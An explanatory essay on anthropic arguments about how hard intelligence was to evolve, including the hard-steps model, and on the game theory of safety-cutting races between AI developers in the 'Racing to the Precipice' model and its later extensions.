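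Neither assumption's problems are obviously worse, so it makes sense to ask what follows from each. We already have the answer for SIA. Under SSA with a reference class such as "evolved intelligent beings", every member comes from a planet where evolution succeeded, whether intelligence is hard or not, so our existence favours neither scenario. Other facts can still be evidence about intelligence if we could have failed to observe them. For example, suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets like ours. Finding it on Earth makes the common case a hundred times as likely as the rare one, because we could have evolved on a planet without it.

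### Clever animals

The selection effect guarantees that everything our ancestors needed evolved at least once in their own line, but not that any of it evolved again elsewhere. Under SSA, each case of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, is therefore evidence that the ability isn't extremely hard to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system, and also an ancestor of earthworms. Octopuses nevertheless have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they remember things, communicate visually and use tools. Crows and ravens, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves and use deception to hide food from thieves. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a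 straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and recognise themselves in mirrors.

Evolution got from a worm's nervous system to learning, memory and tool use several times independently. If that had required a 1-in-10^1000 accident, we would expect to find these abilities only in our own ancestors.

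How much this helps depends on whether these animals' brains work like ours in the ways that matter. Chess programs beat every human, but nobody can turn one into a general intelligence by making it bigger. Making an octopus's brain bigger might not produce general intelligence either.

Luck could also have come earlier, in something that all these lineages inherited. Nervous systems evolved only once, and evolving the neuron may have required solving an extraordinarily hard design problem. We might also overlook such luck. Eyes seem easy to evolve because they appeared in many lineages with very different anatomy, but all of those lineages use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which their common ancestor already had. Some obscure gene in the ancestor we share with octopuses may likewise have made intelligence easier to evolve. The luck could also lie in the planet, in its geology or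 its place in the Solar System. Shulman and Bostrom worried less about the planet, since AI designers don't face hazards such as meteorites.

No other living species has human-level intelligence, but this is very weak evidence about how hard the remaining step from crow-level intelligence was. Humans have driven many species to extinction and taken over the role of dominant tool-user. If the first species to reach our level usually prevents a second, most civilisations will find themselves alone even if that step is easy. Neanderthals may be an example, although researchers still debate whether modern humans caused their extinction.

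### Carter's argument from timing

Carter argued in 1983 that the timing of our evolution is evidence that intelligence is rare. He compared how long evolution took to produce us, which Shulman and Bostrom put at about 4 billion years, with how long Earth can support life, which they put at about 5.5 billion. He then considered the unknown average time evolution would need to produce a civilisation if the planet lasted forever.

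The average time a civilisation takes to evolve on a planet like Earth depends on genes and natural selection, while the habitable period depends on how the Sun burns. There is no reason for them to be similar, and the average could be anything from thousands of years to trillions of trillions. So it is probably either much shorter than the habitable period or much longer. If it were much shorter, civilisations would usually appear on young planets, but ours appeared on an old one. Carter concluded that the average is probably much longer, and that most planets like Earth never produce a civilisation. Observers on the few that do will naturally find that their civilisation arose within the habitable period.

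The selection effect explains why intelligence appeared late in Earth's habitable period but before it ended, which would otherwise be a strange coincidence. The argument has two weak points, both of which later critics have challenged. It requires spreading belief over a huge range of timescales, and it assumes that nothing delayed intelligence on a planet where it could evolve easily.

### Hanson's locks

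Carter pictured the path to intelligence as a series of steps, such as the origin of life or of complex cells. A step is hard if, even once everything it depends on is in place, its expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. Hanson used an analogy about locks to explain what a series of hard steps would look like.

In Hanson's example, people pick five locks by trial and error, with expected times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Given unlimited time, the actual times would show fairly well which lock was which. But each person has only one hour for all five locks, and we hear only about those who succeed. A successful run took 0.00491, 0.0865, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours, so we can identify the two easy locks but can't tell the other three apart. Even a lock that should take a million years would take 0.2 or 0.3 hours on average in the successful runs, because a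 run in which it took much longer would have failed.

In a successful run, the time left after the last lock has about the same distribution as the gaps between hard locks. If a fifth of the hour is left, there were probably around four hard locks, and almost certainly not a hundred.

The mathematics behind this is short. Suppose there are n hard steps that must happen in order, each with a small constant chance per billion years: λ1, λ2 and so on up to λn. The chance of finishing all of them by time t is approximately

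λ1 × λ2 × … × λn × t^n / n!

To find what share of the successful planets had finished by time t, we divide this by the same expression for the whole habitable period T. The λs cancel, and so does n!, leaving

(t/T)^n

The difficulty of the steps cancels out of the answer, so only the number of steps affects the timing. A step that takes ten billion years on average has the same effect on the timing as one that takes 10^100 years.

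If Earth has 1.1 billion habitable years left out of 5.5 billion, then t/T, the fraction of its habitable period that has passed, is 0.8. With seven hard steps, 0.8^7 is 21%, which is Hanson's figure for the share of planets with intelligence that would have evolved it as early as Earth did.

| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets at least as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 41% |
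| 7 | 21% |
| 14 | 4% |
| 50 | about 1 in 70,000 |

Shulman and Bostrom said that the timing suggests "fewer than eight" hard steps. That limit is too strict, because something that happens on 21% of planets is not surprising. (If t is 4 billion years, the figure they use elsewhere in the paper, the share falls to 11%, which isn't very surprising either.) A conventional 5% threshold would allow thirteen. We can confidently rule out dozens or hundreds of hard steps, which matters more for AI because engineers would have a much harder time matching hundreds of lucky discoveries than five.

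Estimates of the number of hard steps in our evolution have changed with estimates of how long the Sun will leave Earth habitable. In 1983 Carter assumed that life could last as long as the Sun in its present form, about ten billion years. That meant we had arrived around halfway through, and he proposed only one or two hard steps. Later estimates of the remaining time, based on climate models, were about a billion years, and Carter raised his number accordingly in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Other researchers have found that four steps fit best, or accepted any number up to twelve.

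### How many hard steps are recent

The model also limits how many hard steps are likely to have occurred in any stretch of history. If there were seven and the last occurred close to the present, the other six should be scattered at random over the previous 4.4 billion years. The chance that at least one of those six fell within the 6 million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees is about 0.8%. So at most one hard step, the last, is likely to have occurred in the human line since then.

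The chance that at least one of the six hard steps occurred in the 560 million years since our common ancestor with octopuses is about 56%. Brain evolution as a whole may therefore contain two or perhaps three hard steps.

If most of the hard steps came before nervous systems, that is encouraging for AI, because evolution needed most of its luck for steps that programmers can skip, such as the origin of life, the complex cell and the multicellular body. But Shulman cautioned in his slides that human-level AI might arrive with little warning after AI reaches the level of a mouse or a chimpanzee.

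But the limit applies only to the number of hard steps, not to how hard each one can be. If human language were the only hard step in the past 6 million years, and it needed a combination of mutations so unlikely that it happens on one planet in 10^1000, we would still see the same timing.

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that SIA strongly supports the premise that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, while SSA gives "a mixed picture and perhaps moderate support". "Moderate" seems right for the path from worm to crow, where convergent evolution and timing both support the premise. It is too strong for the path from crow to human, where there is no convergence and one hard step would be enough to make human intelligence extremely hard to evolve.

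### Putting numbers on Carter's argument

Nine years later, Sandberg returned to the subject with Snyder-Beattie and two other co-authors from Oxford. Previous researchers had assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose the steps in advance and used fossil dates to estimate how long each one takes on average. They considered up to four steps: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They deliberately assumed little about the average times at the start, allowing each to be anything from the time a fast bacterium takes to divide up to 10^10 billion years, with every power of ten equally likely.

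With three steps, more than 99% of the resulting probability fell on values that give Earth less than a 1% chance of producing intelligence while it is habitable. More than 90% fell on values that give it less than one chance in a trillion.

Part of this comes from the starting assumptions, which gave about 73% probability to the chance being below 1% even before the fossil evidence. The rest comes from the dates of the steps on Earth, which can rule out short average times but not long ones. A step that took two billion years can't have an average time of a thousand years, but its average could be far longer than two billion, because people only find themselves on planets where the slow steps happened to go quickly. The remaining range runs from about a billion years to 10^10 billion, and only the first one or two of those ten powers of ten give a planet like Earth a decent chance.

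The result depends heavily on the maximum assumed for the average time each step takes. To get even a 10% probability that Earth's chance was better than one in ten, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had to cap that average at about 40 billion years. They thought this was unrealistically low, since a step might need a rare combination of accidents. Someone who believes that evolution usually finds a gradual route could reasonably set a cap like that, and we couldn't prove them wrong from the dates. Finding a second, independent origin of one of the steps would be much better evidence than the dates. Multicellular life, for instance, evolved more than forty times, so it can't be astronomically rare.

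Accepting the self-indication assumption (SIA) reverses the result, as in 2012. Without it, the 2021 calculation strengthens Carter's claim that intelligent life is rare and weakens the premise that the evolutionary argument needs. The calculation doesn't transfer directly to AI, because the steps that make intelligence look so improbable include the evolution of sex and complex cells, which programmers don't need to recreate.

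The hard-steps model can at least be tested. The chance of completing n hard steps in time t grows as t^n, and a typical red dwarf star lasts about a trillion years. If planets around red dwarfs were as suitable for life as those around stars like the Sun, they should therefore host between 4 and 10 orders of magnitude more civilisations, and we would expect to live on one of them. Because we orbit the Sun instead, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predicted that something makes planets around red dwarfs at least 10,000 times less hospitable, which should be possible to check with climate models.

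### Steps that can be lost

The inference about recent ancestry assumes that evolutionary steps are permanent, but an asteroid could destroy the only animals that had taken one. Shulman and Bostrom noticed this problem but thought plausible rates of disaster would make little difference. They also conceded that the model couldn't detect a dead end, such as an early type of nervous system that spreads everywhere, keeps out better designs and never leads to intelligence.

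Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, added disasters and evolutionary dead ends to the model and found that hard steps no longer need to be evenly spaced. If a disaster usually wipes out an innovation within ten million years, the planets that reach intelligence are mostly those where the next step came before the disaster, so their inhabitants will see two very hard steps close together in their past. If complex life is more fragile than simple life, the steps bunch up towards the present, and several of the many improvements in the past 500 million years could have been hard steps. Dead ends have a similar effect, because the right step must happen before the wrong one does.

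How much this matters for AI depends on what a disaster would have to destroy. A disaster could undo the evolution of neurons only by killing every animal that has them, and no mass extinction has come close. An ability found only in a few thousand apes in one region is much easier to lose. The loophole is therefore widest in the human line, where the claim of at most one hard step was most useful. After all, there could have been several hard steps since our common ancestor with chimpanzees, if each was at serious risk of disappearing within a few million years.

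### Were there any hard steps?

The hard-steps model comes mostly from physicists, economists and futurists. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) examined the model in light of the history of Earth and its organisms, and questioned whether there is anything for it to explain.

They acknowledged that the record fits the model quite well. The five steps researchers most often propose are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The average gap between them is 0.84 billion years, close to the gap of about 0.92 billion years expected for five hard steps spread over 5.5 billion years.

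These steps are usually thought improbable because each seems to have happened only once. But later origins may have died out without leaving recognisable fossils. Plants and algae descend from a cell that swallowed a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long regarded this as a unique event, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would probably never have heard of them. The first lineage to succeed may instead have taken all the available space, as humans perhaps did, or changed the environment so that no other lineage could repeat the step. Life itself may be an example of such a change, since oxygen from photosynthesis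 destroyed the chemical conditions in which life began.

Mills and colleagues also answered Carter's claim that nothing would have delayed intelligence on a planet where it was easy to evolve. People need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much only for about the last 400 million years, or 9% of Earth's history. Intelligence may have come late because Earth couldn't support it earlier. The researchers presented this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and didn't claim to have falsified that model.

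Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already considered oxygen, running a version of their calculation in which the last two steps were impossible until the air and the land were suitable. They still found over 60% of the probability on values that give intelligence less than one chance in a trillion. This is partly because a delay of hundreds of millions of years after the conditions were right is still too long for an easy step, and partly because the calculation allows the same very wide range of possible averages. They also objected that an environmental explanation has to account for every slow step, including complex cells, which seem to need far less oxygen than people do.

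The oxygen argument is still useful for thinking about AI, though. If the period in which people could evolve began 400 million years ago and has 1.1 billion years left, then t/T is 0.4/1.5, or about 0.27. With one hard step in that period, 27% of successful planets would have finished as early as we did, compared with 7% for two steps and about 2% for three. So if Mills and colleagues are right about oxygen, Carter's case that intelligence is rare gets weaker, while the case that our recent ancestry contains few hard steps gets stronger, at least for steps that disasters couldn't undo.

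Telescopes may eventually settle part of the dispute. Oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on old planets like Earth if there are no hard steps, and rare if photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen is hard. But even finding oxygen on many planets would not show how hard it is for clever animals to evolve into people, which is the part that matters most for AI. Astronomers would need to find signs of alien technology to learn about that.

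## The model in "Racing to the Precipice" and its equilibria

The evolutionary argument is about whether anyone can build human-level AI. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues assumed that somebody will, and that the first such AI will be extremely powerful. They modeled how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first, using formulas short enough to check by hand.

### The rules of the race

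Each of n teams has a capability c, which is its skill at building AI. Capabilities are independent random draws between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

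For example, a team with capability 0.9 that chooses complete safety, a level of 1, scores −0.1. A team with capability 0.5 that chooses a safety level of 0.3 scores 0.2, so it wins and everyone faces a 70% chance of disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) reused the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* and pointed out that the disaster could be anything that leaves every team with nothing, not only extinction. An accident that led to a complete ban on the technology might do this.

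Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so µ measures how much the teams differ in skill relative to that penalty. If µ is 0.1, the weakest team can overtake the strongest by giving up a tenth of its safety. If µ is 10, most gaps between two teams are too wide to close, even if the weaker team gives up all its safety.

A racing team still has a reason to take some precautions, as the online reading-group post *Superintelligence 28* pointed out about Bostrom's shorter description of the model in his book. If precautions had only drawbacks, no team would take them, even without competition. But a team that takes none would gain nothing of value by winning, so it would often accept a smaller chance of winning something better.

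Armstrong and colleagues found the model's Nash equilibrium, in which no team gains by changing only its own choice, for three cases: when nobody knows any team's capability, when each team knows only its own, and when everyone knows everyone's. They thought real teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each cutting its safety a little in response to the others' cuts.

### No information

If no team knows even its own capability, all teams are in the same position, so in a symmetric equilibrium they all choose the same safety level s. Suppose one team considers cutting its safety level by a tiny amount ε.

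The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, whatever the number of teams. Winning gives it s on average and losing gives it (1 − e)s, so each extra win is worth the difference, es. The expected gain is therefore ε × es/µ. But the team already wins with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε whenever it does, which costs ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost balance:

es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

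Safety can't exceed 1, so the teams choose complete safety whenever µ is at least en. For smaller µ, the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). With two teams and e = 1, the risk is 50% at µ = 1 and zero at µ = 2.

This calculation only considers tiny changes in safety, but the equilibrium also holds against large ones. Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 1, so that the equilibrium safety is 0.5. A team that stays at 0.5 wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.25. If it drops to 0.4 while the other team stays at 0.5, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, but its payoff falls to 0.238. At 0.25, it wins about 72% of the time, but its payoff is only 0.18. Raising safety to 0.6 also lowers the payoff, to 0.243. The payoff has a single peak for other values of n, e and µ too, because each further cut in safety adds proportionally less to the chance of winning and takes away proportionally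 more of what the team stands to gain.

The outcome is still bad for the teams themselves. If both had chosen complete safety, each would have won half the time with no risk, for an expected payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.25. The abstract describes each team as taking "the correct amount of safety precautions", but that amount is correct only for a team that can't influence what the others do.

### Private information

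If each team knows its own capability x, but knows only the range its rivals' capabilities come from, it can choose a different safety level for each value of x. The equilibrium is then a rule, s(x), that all the teams follow. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that a more capable team always gets a higher score, because otherwise a team could gain by destroying some of its own capability. The most capable team therefore always wins.

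A team of capability x wins if all n − 1 rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/µ)^(n−1). If it cuts its safety by ε, it also beats rivals who are slightly stronger. Scores rise with capability at the rate 1 − s′(x), where s′(x) is the slope of the rule, so the cut lets it overtake rivals who are up to ε/(1 − s′(x)) ahead of it. The chance that the strongest rival falls in that narrow band is

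ε × (n − 1)x^(n−2) / ((1 − s′(x)) µ^(n−1))

Each of these extra wins is again worth es. The cost is ε times the probability of winning anyway. Setting the gain equal to the cost and cancelling the common factors leaves

e(n − 1) s(x) = x(1 − s′(x))

A rule that is proportional to x satisfies this equation:

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

Teams with capability above en − e + 1 choose complete safety. With two teams, the denominator is 1 + e, so at e = 1 each team's safety level is half its capability.

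The strongest of n teams has an average capability of nµ/(n + 1). If µ is below en − e + 1, no team reaches the cap, and the risk of disaster is

1 − nµ / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1))

If µ is above it, the risk is

(en − e + 1)^n / ((n + 1)µ^n)

For two teams with e = 1, this comes to 67% at µ = 1 and 33% at µ = 2.

A team can't gain from a large change in its safety level either. Any other safety level gives it the score of a team with some other capability, z. A team of capability z gains nothing from a slightly higher or lower score, because it is already at its best choice. A stronger team with the same score runs less risk, so it has more to win and would gain by raising its score, while a weaker team would gain by lowering it. Each team therefore does best with the score the rule gives for its own capability. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, a team of capability 0.6 gets 0.18 by following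 the rule, which sets its safety level at 0.3. It would get 0.16 from a safety level of either 0.2 or 0.4, and 0.1 from a safety level of 0.1, at which it would be certain to win.

### Public information

When every team knows every team's capability, only the gap Δ between the two strongest teams matters. The runner-up starts Δ behind, so it can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's.

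Suppose the leader's safety is S. If the runner-up overtakes it, the runner-up's payoff is at most S − Δ, and if it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)S. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if S − Δ is greater than (1 − e)S, which means that S is greater than Δ/e. So the leader can raise its safety as far as

S = Δ/e

before the runner-up has a reason to compete, or to complete safety if Δ is at least e.

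With a gap of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The runner-up would have to lower its safety to 0.2 to catch up, and winning would then give it an expected payoff of 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth half of 0.4, which is also 0.2, so the runner-up gains nothing by competing. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up would compete, because winning at just under 0.3 is better than accepting 0.25. Weaker teams would have to take even bigger risks to win, so they don't compete either.

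The average gap between the top two of n teams is µ/(n + 1). If µ is less than e, the leader never reaches complete safety, and the risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). If µ is e or more, leads longer than e are partly wasted, since safety can't go above 1, and the formula needs a correction:

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n + 1)µ^n)

For two teams with e = 1, the risk is 67% at µ = 1 and 42% at µ = 2.

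The leader can't gain from a large change in its safety level, since raising it would let the runner-up win and lowering it would only make the leader's own victory more dangerous. But this depends on the runner-up's safety level. If the runner-up took full precautions, the leader could take more precautions too and still win. The leader stays at Δ/e because the runner-up's safety level is (1 − e)Δ/e, which would let the runner-up win if the leader took more precautions. At those levels the two scores are equal, so either ties must go to the more capable team or the leader must stay slightly below Δ/e.

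The runner-up could also choose a lower level of safety, and in the example it could take no precautions at all. The leader would then have to go down to 0.2 to stay ahead. The runner-up would be content to lose, because a payoff of half of 0.2 is better than what it would get by winning with an AI that is certain to cause a disaster. Neither team would gain by changing its choice alone, so this is also a Nash equilibrium. In general there is one for every level of the leader's safety from Δ to Δ/e, and Armstrong and colleagues chose the safest without mentioning the others.

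The paper's choice of equilibrium is reasonable. A runner-up that takes no precautions is making a threat it would regret if the leader made a mistake and let it win, while at a safety level of (1 − e)Δ/e it would do no worse by winning than by losing. But the choice affects the results whenever e is below 1. With two teams and e and µ both at 0.5, the risk of disaster is 67% in the safest equilibria and 83% in the most dangerous.

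### Why information usually raises the risk

The table gives the risk of disaster from the formulas, with public information at its safest equilibrium.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
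| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

Ignorance is the safest case in every row, and the formulas imply that it is never riskier than the other two. For example, when e = 1 and µ = 2, two teams that know nothing about capabilities both choose complete safety, because on average cutting safety loses a team at least as much as it gains. If their capabilities are 1.2 and 0.8 and each team knows only its own, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the risk is 40%. If both capabilities are public, the leader knows that its lead is 0.4, so it chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the risk is 60%.

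Information can also reduce the risk. If the capabilities are 1.8 and 0.2, a leader who knows both takes full precautions, while one who knows only its own chooses a safety level of 0.9 and leaves a 10% risk. But learning that the rival is far behind can at most eliminate the risk, while learning that it is close can increase it a lot. With these values of e and µ, the gap between the teams is less than 1 in three races out of four, and the leader cuts its precautions in all of them, which is why the risk in the public case averages 42%.

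Armstrong and colleagues called this an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm that comes from spreading true information. According to their abstract, the danger grows the more the teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. In the body of the paper, ignorance is still always safest, but which of the other two cases is safer depends on the enmity between the teams and on how much capability matters.

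For any number of teams, if µ is no greater than e, public information is safer than private when e is below 1 and equally dangerous when e is 1. For two teams with e = 0.5, public information remains safer until µ reaches 5/3, where the risk is 27% in both cases, and private information is safer after that. At e = 0.1, the risks don't become equal until µ is about 4.1, where both are about 2%.

The reason is that different races are dangerous in the two cases. With private information, teams take big risks when their own capability is low, so the winner is dangerous only if all the teams happen to be weak. The chance of that shrinks like 1/µ^n as µ grows. With public information, the leader takes big risks when the runner-up is close behind, however strong they both are, and the chance of a close race shrinks only like 1/µ. With two teams and e = 0.5, doubling µ from 4 to 8 cuts the private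 risk to a quarter, from 4.7% to 1.2%, but only halves the public risk, from 12% to 6%.

The advantage of public information at low µ depends on which equilibrium the teams reach. In the third row of the table, the public figure of 67% is lower than the private figure of 78%, but the most dangerous public equilibria give 83%.

### Capability and enmity

Raising µ lowers the risk in all three cases, unless the risk is already zero. When skill differs widely, cutting precautions rarely changes who wins, so teams have less reason to do it. As µ approaches 0, the teams are almost equally skilled, any cut could decide the race, and the only equilibrium is for no team to take any precautions.

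Lowering the enmity makes losing less painful, so there is less to gain from overtaking a rival. The abstract says only that extra enmity "can" increase the danger, and the body says that reducing it always helps. The size of the effect differs a great deal between the cases. With two teams and µ = 1, the risks are:

| Enmity | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
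| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |

As e approaches 0, the public risk disappears but the private risk levels off at 33%. It seems strange that teams who hardly mind losing would run such a high risk of disaster.

A team near the bottom of the capability range can win only against even weaker rivals, so it almost never faces the consequences of its own lack of safety, and it takes very few precautions. A slightly stronger team doesn't much mind losing to an even stronger one, but it doesn't want the reckless weak team to win, so it keeps its own safety low enough to stay ahead. The team above it does the same, and so on up the range. With very low enmity, each team's safety ends up roughly equal to its capability, up to the cap.

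If enmity (e) is exactly 0, there is also an equilibrium in which every team chooses complete safety, the best possible outcome. Any enmity removes this equilibrium, because the weakest teams would then gain by cutting safety. So when capabilities are private, building trust helps less than the general claim about enmity suggests, unless the teams can also agree on what precautions to take.

### The number of teams

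With no information or public information, more teams mean more risk. Armstrong and colleagues said that each extra team strictly increases the risk in these cases, which is slightly too strong, because without information the risk can stay at zero. When e = 0.5 and µ = 4, for example, it is zero with up to eight teams and 11% with nine. With public information, each extra team does increase the risk, because a larger field is more likely to contain two strong teams with almost the same capability. In the table, the risk is 12% with two teams and 27% with five.

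Under private information, adding teams has two opposing effects. Each team faces more competition, so it takes fewer precautions at any given capability. But the winner is the strongest of a larger group, so it is likely to be more capable, and more capable teams are safer. With e = 0.5, five teams are more dangerous than two until µ reaches about 3.8, and slightly safer above that. At µ = 4, the risk is 4.0% for five teams and 4.7% for two.

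Even when capability matters a lot, more teams are not always better, although the paper's comparison of two teams with five could suggest they are. Under the formula, at the same values of e and µ, the risk falls to about 3.1% for three or four teams, then rises to 6.4% for six, 12.5% for seven and 34% for ten. For any value of µ, the extra competition eventually outweighs the benefit of a stronger winner.

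### What the authors suggested doing

Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little about µ, because the technology largely determines it. Their best suggestion was to direct research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

They were more hopeful about reducing enmity. Teams and countries could build trust, share technologies or discoveries, agree on common aims, or merge into joint projects. This might let them agree to take more precautions than they would in equilibrium. In the example above, where each of two teams expects 0.25 from racing and 0.5 from complete safety, both would gain from such an agreement, but each would be tempted to break it.

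"Racing to the Precipice" also recommends encouraging teams to merge. Merging every team into one would remove the race. A partial merger usually helps, though with private information it can backfire slightly, as when five teams become two at µ = 4. The model treats a merged team as one more random draw from the same range, but it would probably be stronger than any of its parts. Accounting for this would make merging look better, since a leader with a longer lead can be more careful. Splitting a team would be useful only in very specific situations, and somebody would have to make sure that the new teams didn't remember each other's capabilities.

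"Racing to the Precipice" suggests encouraging teams to share what they know when both µ and enmity are low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. It says outsiders would probably have limited influence over this, and a footnote warns that secrecy can interfere with building trust. The model's formulas give a rough estimate of how much that matters. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 2, secrecy lowers the risk from 23% to 19%. If secrecy also made the teams more hostile, raising e from 0.5 to about 0.66 would cancel the benefit, and raising it to 1 would push the risk to 33%. So the case for secrecy is weak unless µ is fairly large or the teams are already completely hostile to each other.

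None of this can restore the safest case, in which teams don't know even their own capability. In 2013 the authors thought this was close to the real situation, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Teams will learn their capability as they get nearer to building AI, and that can't be undone. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk would rise from zero to 33% as each team learned its own capability, even if it learned nothing about its rival's.

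### Simplifications

Armstrong and colleagues thought their simple model was enough to gain useful insights, but they listed several ways to make it more realistic. Teams could have uncertain information about each other instead of perfect knowledge or none. They could dislike some rivals more than others, or be unsure how safe their own AI is. The race could also unfold over time instead of going straight to the equilibrium.

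The model also counts only the winner's precautions. A losing team's recklessness harms no one, because its AI was not finished first. And the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. This second assumption matters for the information result. Under public information, a runner-up who is only slightly behind can win for certain by cutting precautions slightly more, so the leader must cut its own precautions heavily in close races. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) later varied how much a small lead raises a team's chance of winning.

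The model's assumption that each unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount is also open to question. Miles Brundage, commenting in *Superintelligence 28*, doubted that safety and capability were so cleanly opposed in practice. Customers might reward careful companies, and AI designed to work closely with people might need to be safe to be useful. He thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well, and valued it mainly for testing assumptions and inspiring richer models.

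When Armstrong and colleagues published the paper in a journal, they added a sentence to the abstract that made its lessons conditional on the results holding in more realistic models. The abstract of the 2013 report does not include this caution.

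## Whether the race model's results hold under other assumptions

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more information, more teams and more enmity can each make an AI race more dangerous. Later researchers kept the basic trade-off between speed and safety but changed other assumptions. In their models, more enmity almost always raises the risk and more teams usually do, but more information can raise or lower it.

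### Luck and information

Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the 2013 model. In their race between two states with scores k1 and k2 (capability minus safety, as before), state 1 wins with probability

exp(m × k1) / (exp(m × k1) + exp(m × k2))

where exp is the exponential function and m is what they call the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the winner is random. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 73% of the time when m is 5 and 88% of the time when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the higher score always wins, as in the 2013 model.

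Luck matters most in close races. Suppose both states know that they are equally capable. In the 2013 model neither takes any precautions, because the smallest cut in safety is enough to win. With luck, a cut of ε raises a state's chance of winning by only mε/4. Winning is worth es more than losing, and the cut costs ε/2 because the state already wins half the time. In equilibrium the gain and the cost balance, so

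s = 2/(em)

With e = 0.9, each state's safety level is 0.22 when m is 10 and 0.44 when m is 5. Both states choose complete safety when m is below about 2.2.

Luck affects the risk less under private information. A typical race between states that know only their own capability isn't close, so a little luck seldom changes who wins, and the states have less reason to become more careful. In a simulation with e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was more dangerous than private information when decisiveness, m, was above about 6, and safer when it was below. At m = 6, a state with a lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time. With unlimited decisiveness, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% for both public and private information, so at these values public information is more dangerous only when m is above about 6 but finite.

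One 2013 result is that, at every level of decisiveness, states that don't know even their own capability are never in more danger than states that do.

Emery-Xu and colleagues concluded that openness helps early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and that secrecy is safer near the end. They compared this with the development of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and it put speed ahead of safety. But Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their historical cases to illustrate the model, and some fit loosely. Their example of a close, public race is the space race. It shows that governments hurry when a rival is just ahead, but it involved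 little danger of a disaster for everyone.

### Rivals who can respond

Teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once, so no team can slow down in response to another team slowing down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance until they decide to stop permanently. A disaster can happen only while at least one firm is advancing, and a firm that stops keeps earning money from what it has built.

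At some point the danger becomes so great that a firm would stop if its rival had stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past this point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will follow. If firms learn of a stop only after a long enough delay, there is also an equilibrium in which both race forever, which makes disaster certain.

Faster news can also make things worse when firms distrust each other. In one example, each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is the sort that would ever stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the firms can still stop together on an agreed date. With somewhat faster news, each prefers to keep going until it has seen the other stop, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about 0.56.

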